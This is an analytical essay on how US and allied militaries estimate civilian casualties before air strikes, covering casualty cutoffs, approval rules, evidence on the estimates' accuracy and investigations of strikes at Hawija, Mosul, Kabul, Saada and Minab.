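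The cutoff was 30 in Iraq and 1 in Afghanistan. Adams attributes the higher number to the early phase of an invasion, when commanders placed less value on central control of targeting. In Afghanistan in 2009, the United States was trying to win over the population. The change therefore doesn't necessarily mean that US leaders had come to value civilian lives thirty times as highly.

Some reports describe these numbers as deaths, although US casualty estimates also count the injured.

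Strikes with the same estimated number of civilian casualties can require a different approver over time. According to Military Times, the Pentagon had given MacFarland more authority since the autumn of 2015 to approve targets where civilians might die. U.S. Central Command had previously decided on the riskier strikes.

### The 2013 rule of "near certainty"

For counterterrorism strikes outside active war zones, the Obama administration's *Procedures for Approving Direct Action Against Terrorist Targets* (2013) required officials to assess how confident they were that there would be no civilian casualties, instead of setting an acceptable number.

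The text, dated 22 May 2013, required near certainty that a known terrorist leader was the lawful target and was at the place to be attacked. It also required near certainty that the attack could be carried out "without injuring or killing non-combatants". Both requirements applied "absent extraordinary circumstances". Officials also had to conclude that capture was not feasible, that the local government could not or would not deal with the threat, and that no other reasonable alternative existed.

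The White House defined non-combatants as people whom the law of war protects from deliberate attack, which excludes members of an enemy force and anyone taking a direct part in hostilities. A bodyguard who belonged to the enemy force would therefore not block a strike, but his wife or child in the same car would.

A strike can meet a standard of near certainty that no civilians will be harmed and still exceed a casualty cutoff, and the reverse is also possible. A strike with a 99% chance of harming nobody and a 1% chance of hitting a hall with 300 people inside would cause three casualties on average (0.01 × 300). An official might accept 99% as near certainty, but a commander with a cutoff of 2 would have to refer the strike if the estimate reflected that average. If a strike on a house were certain to hurt one child, the same commander could approve it under the cutoff, provided it was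 proportionate, but the near-certainty rule would forbid it.

A cutoff of zero comes closest to the 2013 rule but does not match it, because estimates leave out unpredictable passers-by. A strike beside a busy road can have an estimate of zero even though few people would be nearly certain that it would hurt no one.

If an estimate exceeds the cutoff, the staff take the strike to a more senior officer, who may approve it, but if officials lack near certainty, ordinarily nobody may approve it. According to the Washington Examiner's *Drone strikes require 'near certainty' of target ID*, the 2013 text did let the head of an agency ask the President to depart from the rules when an opportunity was fleeting, after a separate legal review.

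The President approved operational plans, which set out the objectives, the legal basis, the weapons and how long the authority would last, after lawyers and senior officials from several departments had reviewed them. He did not sign off on every strike. The Washington Examiner reported that, under an approved plan, the President had to decide on a specific strike against a terrorist leader only if the target was a US citizen or agency heads disagreed.

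The main weakness of the standard is that "near certainty" has no agreed probability. The White House gave no percentage, and told the agencies that carried out strikes to establish harmonized policies for assessing it. One official could take it to mean 95% and another 99.9%. A numerical casualty cutoff, such as 5, leaves less room for such disagreement, although the estimate that staff compare with it may be just as uncertain.

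The rule applied only outside "areas of active hostilities", which the administration later identified as Afghanistan, Iraq and Syria, according to Just Security's *The Presidential Policy Guidance for targeting and capture*. Dilanian (2014) reported in *Obama administration eases policy on preventing civilian casualties in Iraq, Syria* that the White House had confirmed the bombing in Iraq and Syria did not have to meet the standard. So in 2015 a US drone crew needed near certainty for a strike in Yemen but worked under a casualty cutoff in Iraq.

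President Trump's administration replaced the 2013 text with new guidance (White House, 2017). A later White House issued the *Presidential Policy Memorandum Governing Direct Action Counterterrorism Operations*, which again covers strikes outside areas of active hostilities. It is unclear how much of it still applies.

### French and NATO rules

The French armed forces use the same five CDE levels but assign approval authority differently. *Collateral Damage Estimation* (2014), from the French joint doctrine centre (CICDE), links each level to a level of command. If a strike meets all the criteria of level 2, the commander designated for level 2 may authorize it. If it fails any of them, the analyst moves to level 3 and that commander can no longer approve the strike.

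Under the American instruction, the cutoff applies only at level 5, after analysts have counted people. The French scheme can refer a strike to a more senior officer well before any count, when protecting civilians comes to depend on more conditions, such as a particular warhead or a delayed fuse.

CICDE explains that a more senior person decides at higher levels because the risk is higher. This is not entirely consistent with its description of the risk to civilians as constant from level 1 to level 4, because each tighter restriction on the weapon offsets the shorter distance to the civilians. Perhaps CICDE means that more can go wrong at level 4. If a delayed fuse fails and the bomb explodes on the surface, it endangers neighbours whom the estimate treated as safe. A level 1 strike doesn't depend on the fuse in this way.

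At level 5 the risk is no longer constant, and CICDE wants the approver to be "highly aware" that the attack will cause collateral damage. As in the US method, some targets always go to that level. The published doctrine doesn't specify a casualty cutoff or the rank that decides, although French orders for a particular operation might specify both.

CICDE also takes the opposite view from Adams on wounded fighters. It wants planners to consider wounded people near a target in the same way as civilians.

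CICDE describes the French method as fully interoperable with the one that US forces and NATO use, with the same decision process and vocabulary. A French officer in a coalition can therefore read an American "CDE 4 low" without translation, but the two countries may still give the decision to different ranks.

### Why the Pentagon dropped the cutoff

In 2018 the Pentagon removed the casualty cutoff from its doctrine. The change attracted little attention until Defense Daily reported on it three years later. Mike Howard, a Pentagon spokesman, said of such cutoffs that the department "did not find them to be either effective or useful". The Pentagon also described the removal as a lesson from the campaign against ISIS. It did not publish the evidence behind that judgement.

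Marc Garlasco, who worked on targeting for the 2003 invasion of Iraq and later advised the Dutch organization PAX on protecting civilians, thinks the cutoff served little purpose because nobody could trust the estimates. His team used old census figures. A commander learns little from comparing an estimate of 4 with a cutoff of 5 if the actual number could easily be 1 or 20.

Gersten argues that a fixed number doesn't account for the confusion of combat or the decisions that commanders must make in seconds. David Deptula, a retired Air Force lieutenant general, criticized the zero cutoff in particular. He said it went far beyond what the law requires and prolonged the war, which gave ISIS more time to commit atrocities. His argument supports raising the cutoff but doesn't explain why there should be none.

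Sarah Holewinski of Human Rights Watch, who had advised the chairman of the Joint Chiefs on human rights, defended the cutoff as a "forcing mechanism". She argued that having to write down a number before a campaign makes leaders discuss how many civilian casualties they would accept and why, and that without a cutoff they can go to war without that discussion. Chris Woods, then director of Airwars, a group that records civilian harm, made a similar point about commanders who direct air strikes from far away and never meet the people below. He said he might worry less about the cutoff's removal if the military had a reliable way of learning from its errors, but he saw no sign of one.

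Holewinski's argument holds even if Garlasco is right about the estimates. Choosing a number, even one based on poor data, can make a general and a defence secretary talk about civilians before the first strike. But they could have that discussion without a number, and they could also choose one quickly by copying the last campaign's orders.

Since then, the Pentagon has put its public policy on civilian casualties into broader documents. The Department of War's *Annual Report on Civilian Casualties in Connection with United States Military Operations* (2026) cites two of them. Executive Order 13732, from 2016, lists practices for protecting civilians and directs the military to continue them. DoD Instruction 3000.17, from December 2023, standardizes how commands assess and investigate reports of civilian harm. The department's account of the instruction mostly covers what happens after a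 strike and mentions no casualty cutoff.

The rules of engagement still determine which strikes need a more senior officer's approval, but the criteria are now mostly secret. Some system of approval levels evidently survived, because officials told ProPublica that the Trump administration lowered the level of authorization. Since the rules of engagement always set the casualty cutoff, a president or defence secretary could reintroduce one for a single campaign without changing the estimation method.

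### A limit on delegation or a permitted number of deaths

Some people who have studied the cutoff think it leads the officers who use it to treat a certain number of civilian deaths as permitted. Others say it only marks the point at which a commander's discretion ends.

Mathias Delori, a political scientist, wrote in 2020 that the cutoff applies proportionality by setting how many noncombatants Western forces may kill or endanger for a given target. As he reads it, a cutoff of 10 means that pilots may open fire if they expect to kill no more than 10 noncombatants. He discusses a pilot who knowingly dropped a bomb that would kill civilians, because the expected number was below the cutoff, and who said afterwards that he had done his best to minimize civilian casualties. Delori worries that the calculation comes to justify the attack, so that the actual deaths hardly enter the moral judgement.

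Scott Graham, in the International Criminal Law Review in 2018, likewise treated the cutoff as a targeting technique that puts a number on proportionality. The law forbids attackers to aim at civilians but tolerates some deaths that they foresee. Brian Smith argued in the Journal of Military Ethics in 2021 that this distinction fits modern war badly, because a staff that predicts four deaths and goes ahead can be said to intend them. His objection would also apply to a force with no cutoff if it predicted casualties and accepted some of them.

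The former military lawyer defended the cutoff to BuzzFeed News as a way of "deciding who can approve the attack", not whether the attack can happen. CICDE describes the French method in nearly the same terms, as a way to identify the right level of decision. Proportionality still applies below the cutoff, so a commander with a cutoff of 10 must refuse a strike that would kill three civilians to destroy a worn-out truck.

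This is right as a description of the law, but the evidence on how staff understood the cutoff is more mixed. The Joint Chiefs themselves wrote that a commander uses the casualty estimate to determine "if effects can be applied" to the target, as well as who may approve the strike. Calling every estimate up to the cutoff "low" may also have added to the confusion. When an intelligence official asked a special operations drone team how it decided that too many civilians were present, a soldier answered that under 10 they were "good to take the shot". That is very close to what Delori describes, although it is a single remark that BuzzFeed News heard second-hand.

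Gersten's account of the cutoff's origin also supports the critics. On 7 October 2001, the first night of the war in Afghanistan, he was running the Predator drone cell when a drone found Mullah Omar, the Taliban leader, getting into a car. A lawyer at U.S. Central Command in Florida objected that the four people around him might be civilians. Gersten insisted that they were bodyguards but could not prove it, and Omar drove away. Some months later, Gersten told Defense Daily, the command held a conference to agree on casualty numbers in advance. With a cutoff of six and four people near the target, a general could go ahead with the strike and tell the lawyers to stand down.

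On that account, the cutoff began largely as a way to protect commanders from being second-guessed. Gersten criticizes the cutoff and was speaking two decades later, so his version may be one-sided. He also described the number as guidance from the President and senior commanders about how much harm they would tolerate, which is closer to the defenders' view. A cutoff can serve both purposes, since a general must seek her superior's approval for strikes above it and others are expected not to dispute her decisions below it.

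The best test would be how often commanders with a cutoff of, say, 10 rejected strikes with lower estimates because the target wasn't worth the harm. If they did so regularly, the defenders' description would be accurate in practice as well as on paper, but if they almost never did, the cutoff was probably working as an allowance. The US military does not appear to have published such figures.

Abolishing the casualty cutoff doesn't solve the problem its critics raise. Without a cutoff, an officer with full authority may approve any strike she considers proportionate without asking anyone, whether she expects two civilian casualties or forty.

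## What aggregate data show about the accuracy of estimates

A fair test of casualty estimates would compare the estimate for each of several hundred strikes with the number of civilians the strike harmed. The US military does not appear to have published such a comparison. Researchers have mostly had to use a cruder measure, the share of strikes that harm any civilians, and their results range from under 1% to about 20%.

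### The record of pre-planned strikes

The lowest rate comes from McNeal, in *Guest Post*, a summary of his research on US targeting for the legal website Lawfare. He reported on pre-planned operations under U.S. Central Command in which staff had followed the full estimation procedure. Fewer than 1% of them caused civilian casualties. McNeal also gave the causes of those incidents:

- In 70%, positive identification of the target had failed.
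- In 22%, a weapon malfunctioned.
- In 8%, a commander had knowingly accepted the harm as proportionate.

By these figures, fewer than one operation in 1,250 (8% of 1%) caused civilian harm that a commander had decided to accept. McNeal concludes that civilian casualties are rare and usually unintended.

His research drew on interviews, training materials, press accounts, leaked papers and documents the government released during a lawsuit over targeted killing. But his summary doesn't give the number of operations, the years they cover, or how anyone established that the other 99% had harmed nobody. The last omission matters most because a strike would count as a success if nobody noticed its victims.

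The figures also cover the safer part of the air war, because they exclude air support for troops under fire. In *The U.S. Practice of Collateral Damage Estimation and Mitigation*, McNeal acknowledges that combat doesn't always allow staff to follow the procedure. A special operations task force in Afghanistan noticed that air support strikes were more likely to harm civilians when they hit compounds. Incidents of civilian harm fell dramatically after the task force's commander restricted them.

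Even a reliable rate of 1% would show little about how accurate estimates are where civilians live. Suppose 950 of 1,000 strikes hit isolated targets and 50 hit towns. Planners could expect no civilian casualties from any of the 1,000, be wrong only about nine of the strikes in towns, and still have an overall rate below 1%.

### What investigators found on the ground

In 2017 the journalists Azmat Khan and Anand Gopal published a survey of air strikes in northern Iraq, *The Uncounted*, in The New York Times Magazine. They tried to identify every air strike in three places that ISIS had held (the town of Shura, the centre of Qaiyara and a district of east Mosul) and found 103. They visited the sites, interviewed survivors, local officials and informants, and checked what they heard against satellite images and bomb fragments.

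One in five of the US-led coalition strikes identified in the survey had killed civilians. The coalition's own figures for Iraq implied a rate of about one in 157, so the survey's rate was about 31 times as high.

That ratio probably exaggerates how much the coalition missed. Khan and Gopal surveyed built-up areas, while the coalition's rate covered the whole country, including strikes on remote targets. Witnesses can also mistake an Iraqi strike for a coalition one, or describe a fighter as a civilian. But casualty estimates matter most in built-up areas, and the survey is much better evidence about those areas than a national average is.

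Khan later obtained the Pentagon's casualty files through information requests and lawsuits. For a 2021 New York Times investigation, she reviewed 1,311 military assessments of reported civilian casualties in Iraq and Syria from September 2014 to January 2018, and visited about a hundred of the sites. The military had judged 216 of the reports credible, or about one in six. The files cover only strikes that were reported to have caused civilian casualties, so this share isn't a rate of civilian deaths per strike.

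Airwars, the British monitoring group, works mostly from a distance. It collects local news and social media reports of civilian harm, which lets it cover far more strikes than two journalists can visit but makes each case less certain. Its counts give totals, not the share of strikes that killed someone. McNerney, Tarini and colleagues (2022), in *U.S. Department of Defense Civilian Casualty Policies and Procedures*, a RAND Corporation assessment that Congress required, set several outside counts beside official ones:

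| Campaign | Official count | Outside count |
|---|---|---|
| Raqqa, Syria, 2017 | 178 killed, 62 wounded | 774 to 1,600 casualties (Amnesty International, Airwars and others) |
| Syria, 2019 | 21 killed | 490 to 1,118 killed (Airwars) |
| Afghanistan, 2019 | 108 killed | 559 killed (United Nations mission) |

The true numbers probably lie between the two columns. Larry Lewis, an analyst at the research organization CNA, told a British parliamentary inquiry that military counts tend to be too low and independent ones too high. But in *Lesson from Mosul and Raqqa* he harshly criticized Britain's record, which showed one civilian casualty from more than 1,700 strikes in Iraq and Syria. Even at the coalition's rate of one strike in 157, about eleven of those strikes would have killed civilians.

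### Why official counts run low

Most of the gap seems to come from casualties that aerial video doesn't show. Video can show a body in a road but not one under a collapsed roof. McNerney and colleagues cite a study of operations in Afghanistan in 2010, in which assessments from aerial video missed civilian casualties in 19 of 21 cases where ground investigators later found them.

If the military had missed the same share in the operations McNeal describes, a recorded rate of 1% would mean a true rate of about 10%. This is only an illustration, because McNeal's figures may not depend on video, and the 21 cases may have been unusually hard to see from the air, since someone had thought them worth investigating on the ground.

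The campaign against ISIS followed a similar pattern. A Joint Staff review in 2018 examined 191 incidents that the military accepted as credible, 168 of which military sources had identified. Yet outside reports accounted for 58% of the civilian casualties that the Pentagon identified from 2015 to 2017. McNerney and colleagues explain that military sensors are good at detecting small incidents in the open or in vehicles, but worse at detecting civilian harm from strikes on buildings, which usually harm more people.

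The way staff judged reports made this worse. Officially, staff accept a report if civilian casualties are "more likely than not", which Pentagon officials interpret as a 51% probability. McNerney and colleagues read a sample of the files and found that staff had often rejected reports of deaths inside buildings because military images showed no casualties. In effect, staff required proof, and they looked for it in the source least able to show deaths indoors. In several cases, they changed their decision after someone found more footage.

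In *Civilian Casualties*, a 2018 Just Security article, Lewis and a co-author also argued that if the military's counts after strikes are generally too low, its estimates before strikes are presumably too low as well. That doesn't necessarily follow, since the tables use maximum population densities and could overestimate casualties even if the military undercounted the dead afterwards. But the argument is persuasive for strikes on buildings where planners rely on observation, because a crew that can't see a family inside before the attack is unlikely to see them afterwards.

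### The count for 2025

The Pentagon's latest annual report also relies on evidence gathered from a distance. The Department of War counted 153 civilians killed and 243 injured by US operations in 2025. For 2024, it had counted two killed and two injured (Singh and Ali, 2026, *US military operations killed 153 civilians*).

All the casualties in the 2025 total came from three air strikes in Yemen in April, during a campaign against the Houthi movement. The department's table lists 5 dead in Sanaa, 80 at the port of Ras Isa and 68 near Saada. Its text gives 47 dead and 68 injured at Saada, but only the table's figures add up to the total of 153. The units involved used intelligence, imagery and public reports. They did not visit the sites or interview witnesses, because the area was contested.

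Mwatana for Human Rights, a Yemeni organization, sent a field team to several sites. Costs of War, a research project at Brown University, estimates that the same campaign killed 208 people and injured 341. Its death count is 36% higher than the official one, a much smaller gap than in Raqqa or Afghanistan.

The gap may narrow further because, in February 2026, U.S. Central Command was still assessing 15 other incidents in Yemen, and Human Rights Watch's *US Military Claims Legal Compliance Amid Unlawful Killings* (2026) reports three more open cases in Somalia. Zahn (2026) objects in *2025 Civilian Casualties Report Reveals U.S. Civilian Protection Gaps* that the military has not accounted for dozens of victims. The total also excludes deaths in the boat strikes, an exclusion that depends partly on whom the department counts as a civilian.

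Corrections can take years. In the same report, the department acknowledged nine more deaths from 2018, eight in Iraq and one in Somalia. It reopened the Somali case after civil society groups sent new information, and staff reviewed the old strike footage with new methods.

These figures cannot show whether the estimates were accurate, because the department did not publish the estimates for the three strikes. The published total would be 153 whether planners expected about 80 casualties at Ras Isa and whoever approved the strike knowingly accepted them, or planners expected five and the estimate was badly wrong.

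### Why the formula can't detect the wrong target

McNeal's 70% figure is consistent with the Joint Chiefs' remark that misidentification causes most incidents of collateral damage. Misidentification is a serious problem for any system that uses the casualty estimate to decide who approves a strike, because the estimate assumes that the target has been correctly identified.

Suppose the analyst in the command post example was wrong. The men who arrive each evening are relatives, the antennas are for television, and a family of nine lives in the house. The planner counts civilians in the surrounding buildings but treats everyone inside the target house as the enemy. He finds a bomb small enough to spare the neighbours, so the estimate falls from two to zero. The colonel can now approve the strike without asking the general, and when he does, it kills nine civilians.

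A stricter cutoff wouldn't help, because zero is already the lowest possible estimate. A more accurate table of population densities wouldn't help either, because nobody would look up the density for a house they believed was a military headquarters. The general might have questioned the identification if she had seen the file, but she would have seen it only if enough people had lived close by to put the estimate above the cutoff.

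McNeal describes the same problem on a smaller scale. Planners may know that a bomb will kill everyone in the first two rooms of a building and nobody in the third, and choose a smaller bomb to spare the second room. But if the civilians and the fighters have changed places, the strike will kill the civilians in the first room and spare the fighters in the third.

The estimate doesn't allow for weapon malfunctions either, so by McNeal's figures, 92% of incidents came from causes the estimate leaves out. The casualty cutoff could directly affect only the remaining 8%. It may have prevented other incidents by encouraging planners to choose smaller bombs or by leading senior officers to refuse strikes, but those wouldn't appear in a list of incidents.

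The share due to misidentification is uncertain, and Khan's figures are lower than McNeal's 70%. In the files she reviewed, the military blamed misidentification for only about 4% of the credible cases. At the sites she visited, she found it in 17% of incidents, which accounted for nearly a third of the deaths and injuries. Differing definitions probably explain part of the gap. Khan had a separate category for civilians whom nobody had noticed near a genuine target. McNeal's three causes add up to 100%, so he either had no such cases or included them under failed identification.

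Longer observation or more cautious assumptions about who is at home could improve estimates and help protect neighbours who would otherwise go unnoticed, but a better estimate couldn't help a family whose own house was the target.

Misidentification can also distort the count after the strike. A crew that mistakes nine civilians for fighters may report nine dead fighters. Duck of Minerva (2014), an international relations blog, summarized an analysis by Lewis that gave such mistakes as one reason US counts were lower than those of independent groups. The same error can therefore leave the victims out of both the estimate and the official toll, which makes the estimate appear accurate when the two are compared.

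### Whether anyone compares estimates with results

A Joint Staff study recommended in 2010 that the military use real-world data to check its estimation tools. Eight years later, Lewis and his co-author wrote in Just Security that the estimation process had "never been calibrated with real world data". They pointed out that a check might also reveal overestimates, which would let commanders attack some targets they were avoiding unnecessarily.

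Little had changed by early 2021, when Defense Daily asked about the software US analysts use for their estimates. The Pentagon had released nothing on whether the software reduced civilian casualties, and Lewis said "we don't really have an answer". He blamed a lack of dedicated funding and of anyone to champion the work.

Much of this criticism comes from Lewis, who co-wrote the 2010 study, the 2018 article and the RAND assessment, so the three shouldn't count as independent findings. But RAND's team interviewed more than 80 people and collected over 3,000 military documents, and the Pentagon could easily refute the central claim by publishing a comparison.

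Since March 2019, the Joint Chiefs have required a collateral damage assessment after each strike, in which analysts compare the damage outside the target with the estimate. But McNerney and colleagues found that analysts make this assessment only when a first look at the results shows collateral damage. If a bomb kills people hidden inside the target building and leaves the house next door standing, nothing prompts an assessment. The assessments are therefore likely to miss some of the strikes with the least accurate estimates.

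Poor records are another obstacle. Staff typed some strike logs by hand, and one operator told the RAND team that he knew data were missing but couldn't tell how much. After the task force fighting ISIS replaced the system that stored its strike videos, an official had to fly to another country to collect a copy of the old database. Self-defence strikes were especially hard to reconstruct because they often had no planning file.

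U.S. Special Operations Command had shown that better records were possible by building a system that links each strike's casualty estimate to the weapon, the damage assessment and any later allegations of civilian deaths. Comparing estimates with outcomes requires such records, but McNerney and colleagues expected the system to be hard to extend to every U.S. unit in a large war. They also suggested a short report, preferably within 24 hours of any suspected civilian harm, recording whether planners had expected the harm and whether misidentification had caused it.

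There is little public evidence that regular comparisons have begun since. The Pentagon's December 2023 instruction requires commands to document the causes of civilian harm and learn from them, which could include checking estimates. However, the Department of War's 2025 report describes the procedure at length without mentioning a comparison with the casualty estimate. *Internal Pentagon Report Reveals Hegseth Is Willfully Putting Civilians in Danger* (May 2026) suggests that the work has regressed. It reports that the department's inspector general found that the department had not fully implemented any of the required measures to reduce civilian harm, and that the military had stopped funding a database for tracking such harm.

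### How a cutoff selects underestimates

Even if a study found that estimates were right on average, the estimates for strikes that junior commanders approve could still be badly wrong, because a cutoff based on estimated casualties tends to select strikes whose estimates are too low.

Suppose that half of all proposed strikes would kill 6 civilians and the other half would kill 14. Estimates are always wrong by 6, but are equally likely to be too high or too low. The local commander may approve any strike with an estimate of up to 10. There are four equally common cases:

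| True toll | Estimate | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0 | Local commander |
| 6 | 12 | Senior officer |
| 14 | 8 | Local commander |
| 14 | 20 | Senior officer |

Across all four cases, the average estimate is 10 and the average toll is 10, so the estimates are unbiased. But the local commander sees only the estimates of 0 and 8, which average 4. If she approves every strike she is allowed to, those strikes kill 10 civilians on average, two and a half times as many as she expected, even though nobody has cheated or made a careless mistake.

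By contrast, the estimates for the senior officer's strikes are too high on average. They average 16, but the strikes would also kill an average of 10. The cutoff was supposed to send him the more dangerous strikes, but in this example his are no more dangerous than the ones the local commander keeps.

The effect depends on the size of the errors. If estimates were wrong by only 2, the less deadly strikes would have estimates of 4 or 8 and the deadlier ones 12 or 16. The cutoff would then separate them perfectly, and the local commander's average estimate would match the average toll.

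Commanders could use records of past results to correct the larger errors too. In the example, a commander with good records would learn that an estimate of 0 means 6 deaths and an estimate of 8 means 14, and she would refer the second strike to a higher authority. Real errors vary much more, so her correction would be less exact, but she would still know roughly how much to add to a low estimate.

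Analysts who studied only the strikes that local commanders approved would find every estimate 6 too low and might conclude that the population tables were biased. To see the whole pattern, they would also need the strikes that went to senior officers, including those the officers refused, which have no actual toll to compare with the estimate.

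## Investigations of individual strikes that killed more civilians than expected

An inquiry into a single strike can sometimes show how its casualty estimate went wrong, which averages can't. Five strikes by the United States and its allies between 2015 and 2026 each killed at least ten civilians and led to an official inquiry or assessment. The officers who approved the strikes at Hawija, Mosul and Kabul expected no civilian deaths. The estimates for the other two strikes, at Saada and Minab, do not appear to be public.

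### Hawija, June 2015: a bomb factory

On the night of 2 to 3 June 2015, Dutch F-16s bombed a factory in Hawija, an ISIS-held town in northern Iraq. ISIS was using the factory, which stood in an industrial district close to homes, to turn vehicles into bombs. The explosives inside blew up with far more force than the coalition had expected and wrecked much of the district. The Dutch defence ministry later said about 70 people had died, including fighters and civilians whom it could not tell apart. Researchers from PAX, Utrecht University and an Iraqi partner organization interviewed survivors and counted at least 85 civilian dead.

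Planners had expected damage to nearby industrial buildings but no civilian deaths, and the aircraft attacked at night to lower the risk further. The US estimation method leaves out secondary explosions, so any allowance for them depended on a separate judgement about what was in the factory. ISIS had stored much larger quantities of explosives there than the coalition knew. Planners also expected few people in the industrial district at night, but families who had fled fighting elsewhere were living in and around it.

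American officers ran the coalition's targeting and approved the target of the strike. A Dutch officer at the air headquarters in Qatar, whom the coalition called the red card holder, could refuse any mission assigned to Dutch aircraft but allowed this one.

Later that month the Dutch defence minister told parliament that she knew of no civilian deaths from Dutch strikes, although the ministry already had indications of them at Hawija. The Dutch role became public only in 2019, when the broadcaster NOS and the newspaper NRC reported it. The government then set up a commission under Winnie Sorgdrager, a former justice minister, which reported in January 2025. It found that the Dutch forces had relied too heavily on American intelligence and knew too little about the area around the factory, and that they should have taken the possibility of civilian casualties into account. It also criticized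 what the ministry had told parliament. Weeks later, the ministry announced that it had found video of the bombed district that it had thought was lost.

The Dutch government maintains that the strike was lawful on the information available at the time. Survivors who sued the state argue that anyone who bombs a large store of explosives beside homes must allow for the explosives going off. That argument seems strong, because destroying the explosives was the attack's purpose. But that risk can put a strike over the cutoff for higher approval only if it adds to the casualty estimate.

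The red card holder's review is a rare test of what a second approver adds. The officer answered to another government and had full power to refuse the strike, but worked mostly from the same American file. An officer in Washington would have had access to more US intelligence, though it isn't clear that anyone in the US system knew about the displaced families. Asking how much explosive the factory might hold, and how far the blast would then reach, would probably have helped more than requiring approval from a higher-ranking officer.

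### Mosul al-Jadida, March 2017: two snipers on a roof

On 17 March 2017, two ISIS snipers were firing at Iraqi special forces from the top of a house in al-Jadida, a district of west Mosul. The Iraqis asked for help, and a US aircraft dropped one 500-pound guided bomb. The house collapsed on the families sheltering in its lower floors.

Brigadier General Matthew Isler of the US Air Force led the American inquiry, which published its results that May. He concluded that 101 civilians had died in the house and four more next door. Another 36 people whom residents had reported as victims remained unaccounted for.

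The planners had chosen a bomb and fuse setting that should have confined most of the damage to the top of the building. Isler's team calculated that the bomb alone would have damaged no more than about a fifth of the structure. Neither the Americans nor the Iraqis knew civilians were inside, and clouds had hampered drone surveillance for two days. A coalition officer approved the strike under the wider delegation of authority that commanders had introduced in 2016.

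Isler blamed the collapse on explosives that ISIS had placed in the house. His team found residues that did not match the American bomb, and calculated that the hidden explosives were more than four times as powerful as the bomb's charge. Survivors and neighbours told journalists and human rights researchers that they had seen no such explosives. If the witnesses are right, the planners misjudged what the bomb would do to the building. Isler's account would mean that explosives at the target added to the blast, as at Hawija.

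In either case, the estimate had left out the people inside. The Iraqi authorities had told Mosul's residents to stay at home during the battle, so planners had good reason to assume that any intact house was occupied. But even a standard calculation would have been far too low. Suppose the table gives 5 people per 1,000 square feet of housing (an invented figure) and the house had 3,000 square feet. The analyst would expect 15 people. More than 100 were there because neighbours had gathered in a house they thought was sturdy, and a table of ordinary densities doesn't account for such gatherings.

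A general would have had the same unclear information, but might still have asked whether two snipers justified dropping a 500-pound bomb on a house in a district full of people who had been ordered to stay indoors. Officers of any rank must make that judgement about proportionality. A senior officer further from the fighting might have found it easier to tell the Iraqis to wait or go around, though this would have put the soldiers under fire at greater risk.

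### Kabul, August 2021: a white Toyota

On 26 August 2021, during the American evacuation of Afghanistan, a suicide bomber killed 13 US service members and about 170 Afghans at Kabul airport. US intelligence warned of another attack, possibly with a white Toyota Corolla. Three days later an American drone fired a missile at a white Corolla in a courtyard near the airport. It killed Zemari Ahmadi, who worked for an American aid group, and nine members of his family, seven of them children.

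Drone crews and analysts had followed Ahmadi's car for about eight hours. He had stopped at a building that they linked to the Afghan branch of ISIS, given colleagues lifts and loaded containers into the car. The analysts thought the containers held explosives, but they held water for his home. These ordinary errands all fitted the theory that he was preparing an attack. The commander of the strike cell, the team directing the drones, approved the strike as self-defence, believing it would harm no civilians.

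Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force's inspector general, reviewed the strike that autumn. He found no violation of the law of war and blamed errors in execution, confirmation bias and poor communication. The drone video showed a child near the car about two minutes before the launch, although Said thought a viewer would have had to be looking for the child to notice. He recommended that strike cells include people whose job is to challenge the identification of the target. In December the Pentagon decided to punish no one, and the head of Ahmadi's aid group objected.

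Critics also question whether the belief was reasonable. Eight hours is far longer than most dynamic strikes allow, and nobody used the time to find out who the driver was. The military's defenders can point to the bombing three days earlier and to the harm a real car bomb could have done at the airport.

There is some evidence of how senior officers would have judged the file. On 1 September General Mark Milley, then the most senior officer in the US armed forces, publicly called the strike "righteous". The military acknowledged its mistake on 17 September, a week after The New York Times had reconstructed Ahmadi's day from security cameras and interviews with his colleagues. Milley did not recognise the mistake despite his rank, though he was defending a decision already taken and may have been less critical than he would have been beforehand.

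CNN reported that the CIA had sent an urgent warning that civilians, possibly children, were in the area, but that it arrived seconds before the missile hit. The strike cell did not have to wait for a general's permission because it treated the strike as self-defence. If it had needed permission, a ten-minute wait might have helped more than the general's judgement, because the warning would have arrived in time.

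### Saada, April 2025: a migrant detention centre

On 28 April 2025, during the US air campaign against the Houthis in Yemen, an American strike hit a detention centre in Saada where the Houthis held African migrants. The Pentagon has accepted that the strike killed dozens of civilians.

The public evidence on this strike is much thinner. The Pentagon does not appear to have published the casualty estimate, the approver's rank or an explanation of how a detention centre became a target. There are at least three possibilities:

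- Planners took the building for a Houthi military site. They would then have treated the people inside as the enemy, and the estimate could have been close to zero.
- Planners had the right building on file as a detention centre, but the no-strike list or the check against it failed.
- Planners knew that migrants were inside and someone accepted the expected deaths. The estimate should then have been high, and the strike should have gone to a senior officer.

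Critics say the United States has little excuse for not knowing that the compound held detainees. In January 2022, aircraft of the Saudi-led coalition bombed a prison in the same compound and killed dozens of detainees, and the attack made news around the world. Amnesty International investigated the 2025 strike and argued that the United States should have known about the detainees.

According to Human Rights Watch, the Pentagon said its forces had "a strong record of compliance with the law of war" when it sent its 2025 casualty report to Congress on 10 August 2026. The group disagrees and calls the killings unlawful. Outsiders can't resolve that dispute without knowing what whoever approved the strike believed about the building.

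If planners had misidentified the building, senior and junior approvers alike would have read that it was a military site. But the relevant fact was in old news reports, so anyone who searched for the compound's history could have found it, whatever their rank. Requiring someone to make that search would have protected the migrants better than a lower cutoff for senior approval.

### Minab, February 2026: the established facts

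The strike on the girls' school in Minab, in southern Iran, is the deadliest of the five cases and has the most reporting on how the target was chosen. Most of that reporting relies on anonymous officials because the Pentagon has been slow to publish its own inquiry.

A missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school during the school day on 28 February 2026, the first day of the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran. The provincial governor put the time of the strike at about 10:45 a.m., roughly an hour after the bombing started, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

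Sources disagree on the number of dead. Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 adults were killed. Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, cited a reported total of 168, including pupils and staff (OHCHR, 2026). American legislators have cited about 175 dead, including 120 children. Iranian health officials reported nearly 100 wounded, according to ProPublica.

The history of the site is better documented. The school shares a block with buildings used by the naval branch of Iran's Revolutionary Guards, and its site was once part of their base. The New York Times (2026) found from satellite images that a fence had separated the building from the base by 2016. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* reports that other images show new walls and a separate entrance, and that public sources identified a school there. It isn't clear exactly when the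 school opened. Just Security explains that the naval buildings were lawful targets, so the main factual dispute is about the school building.

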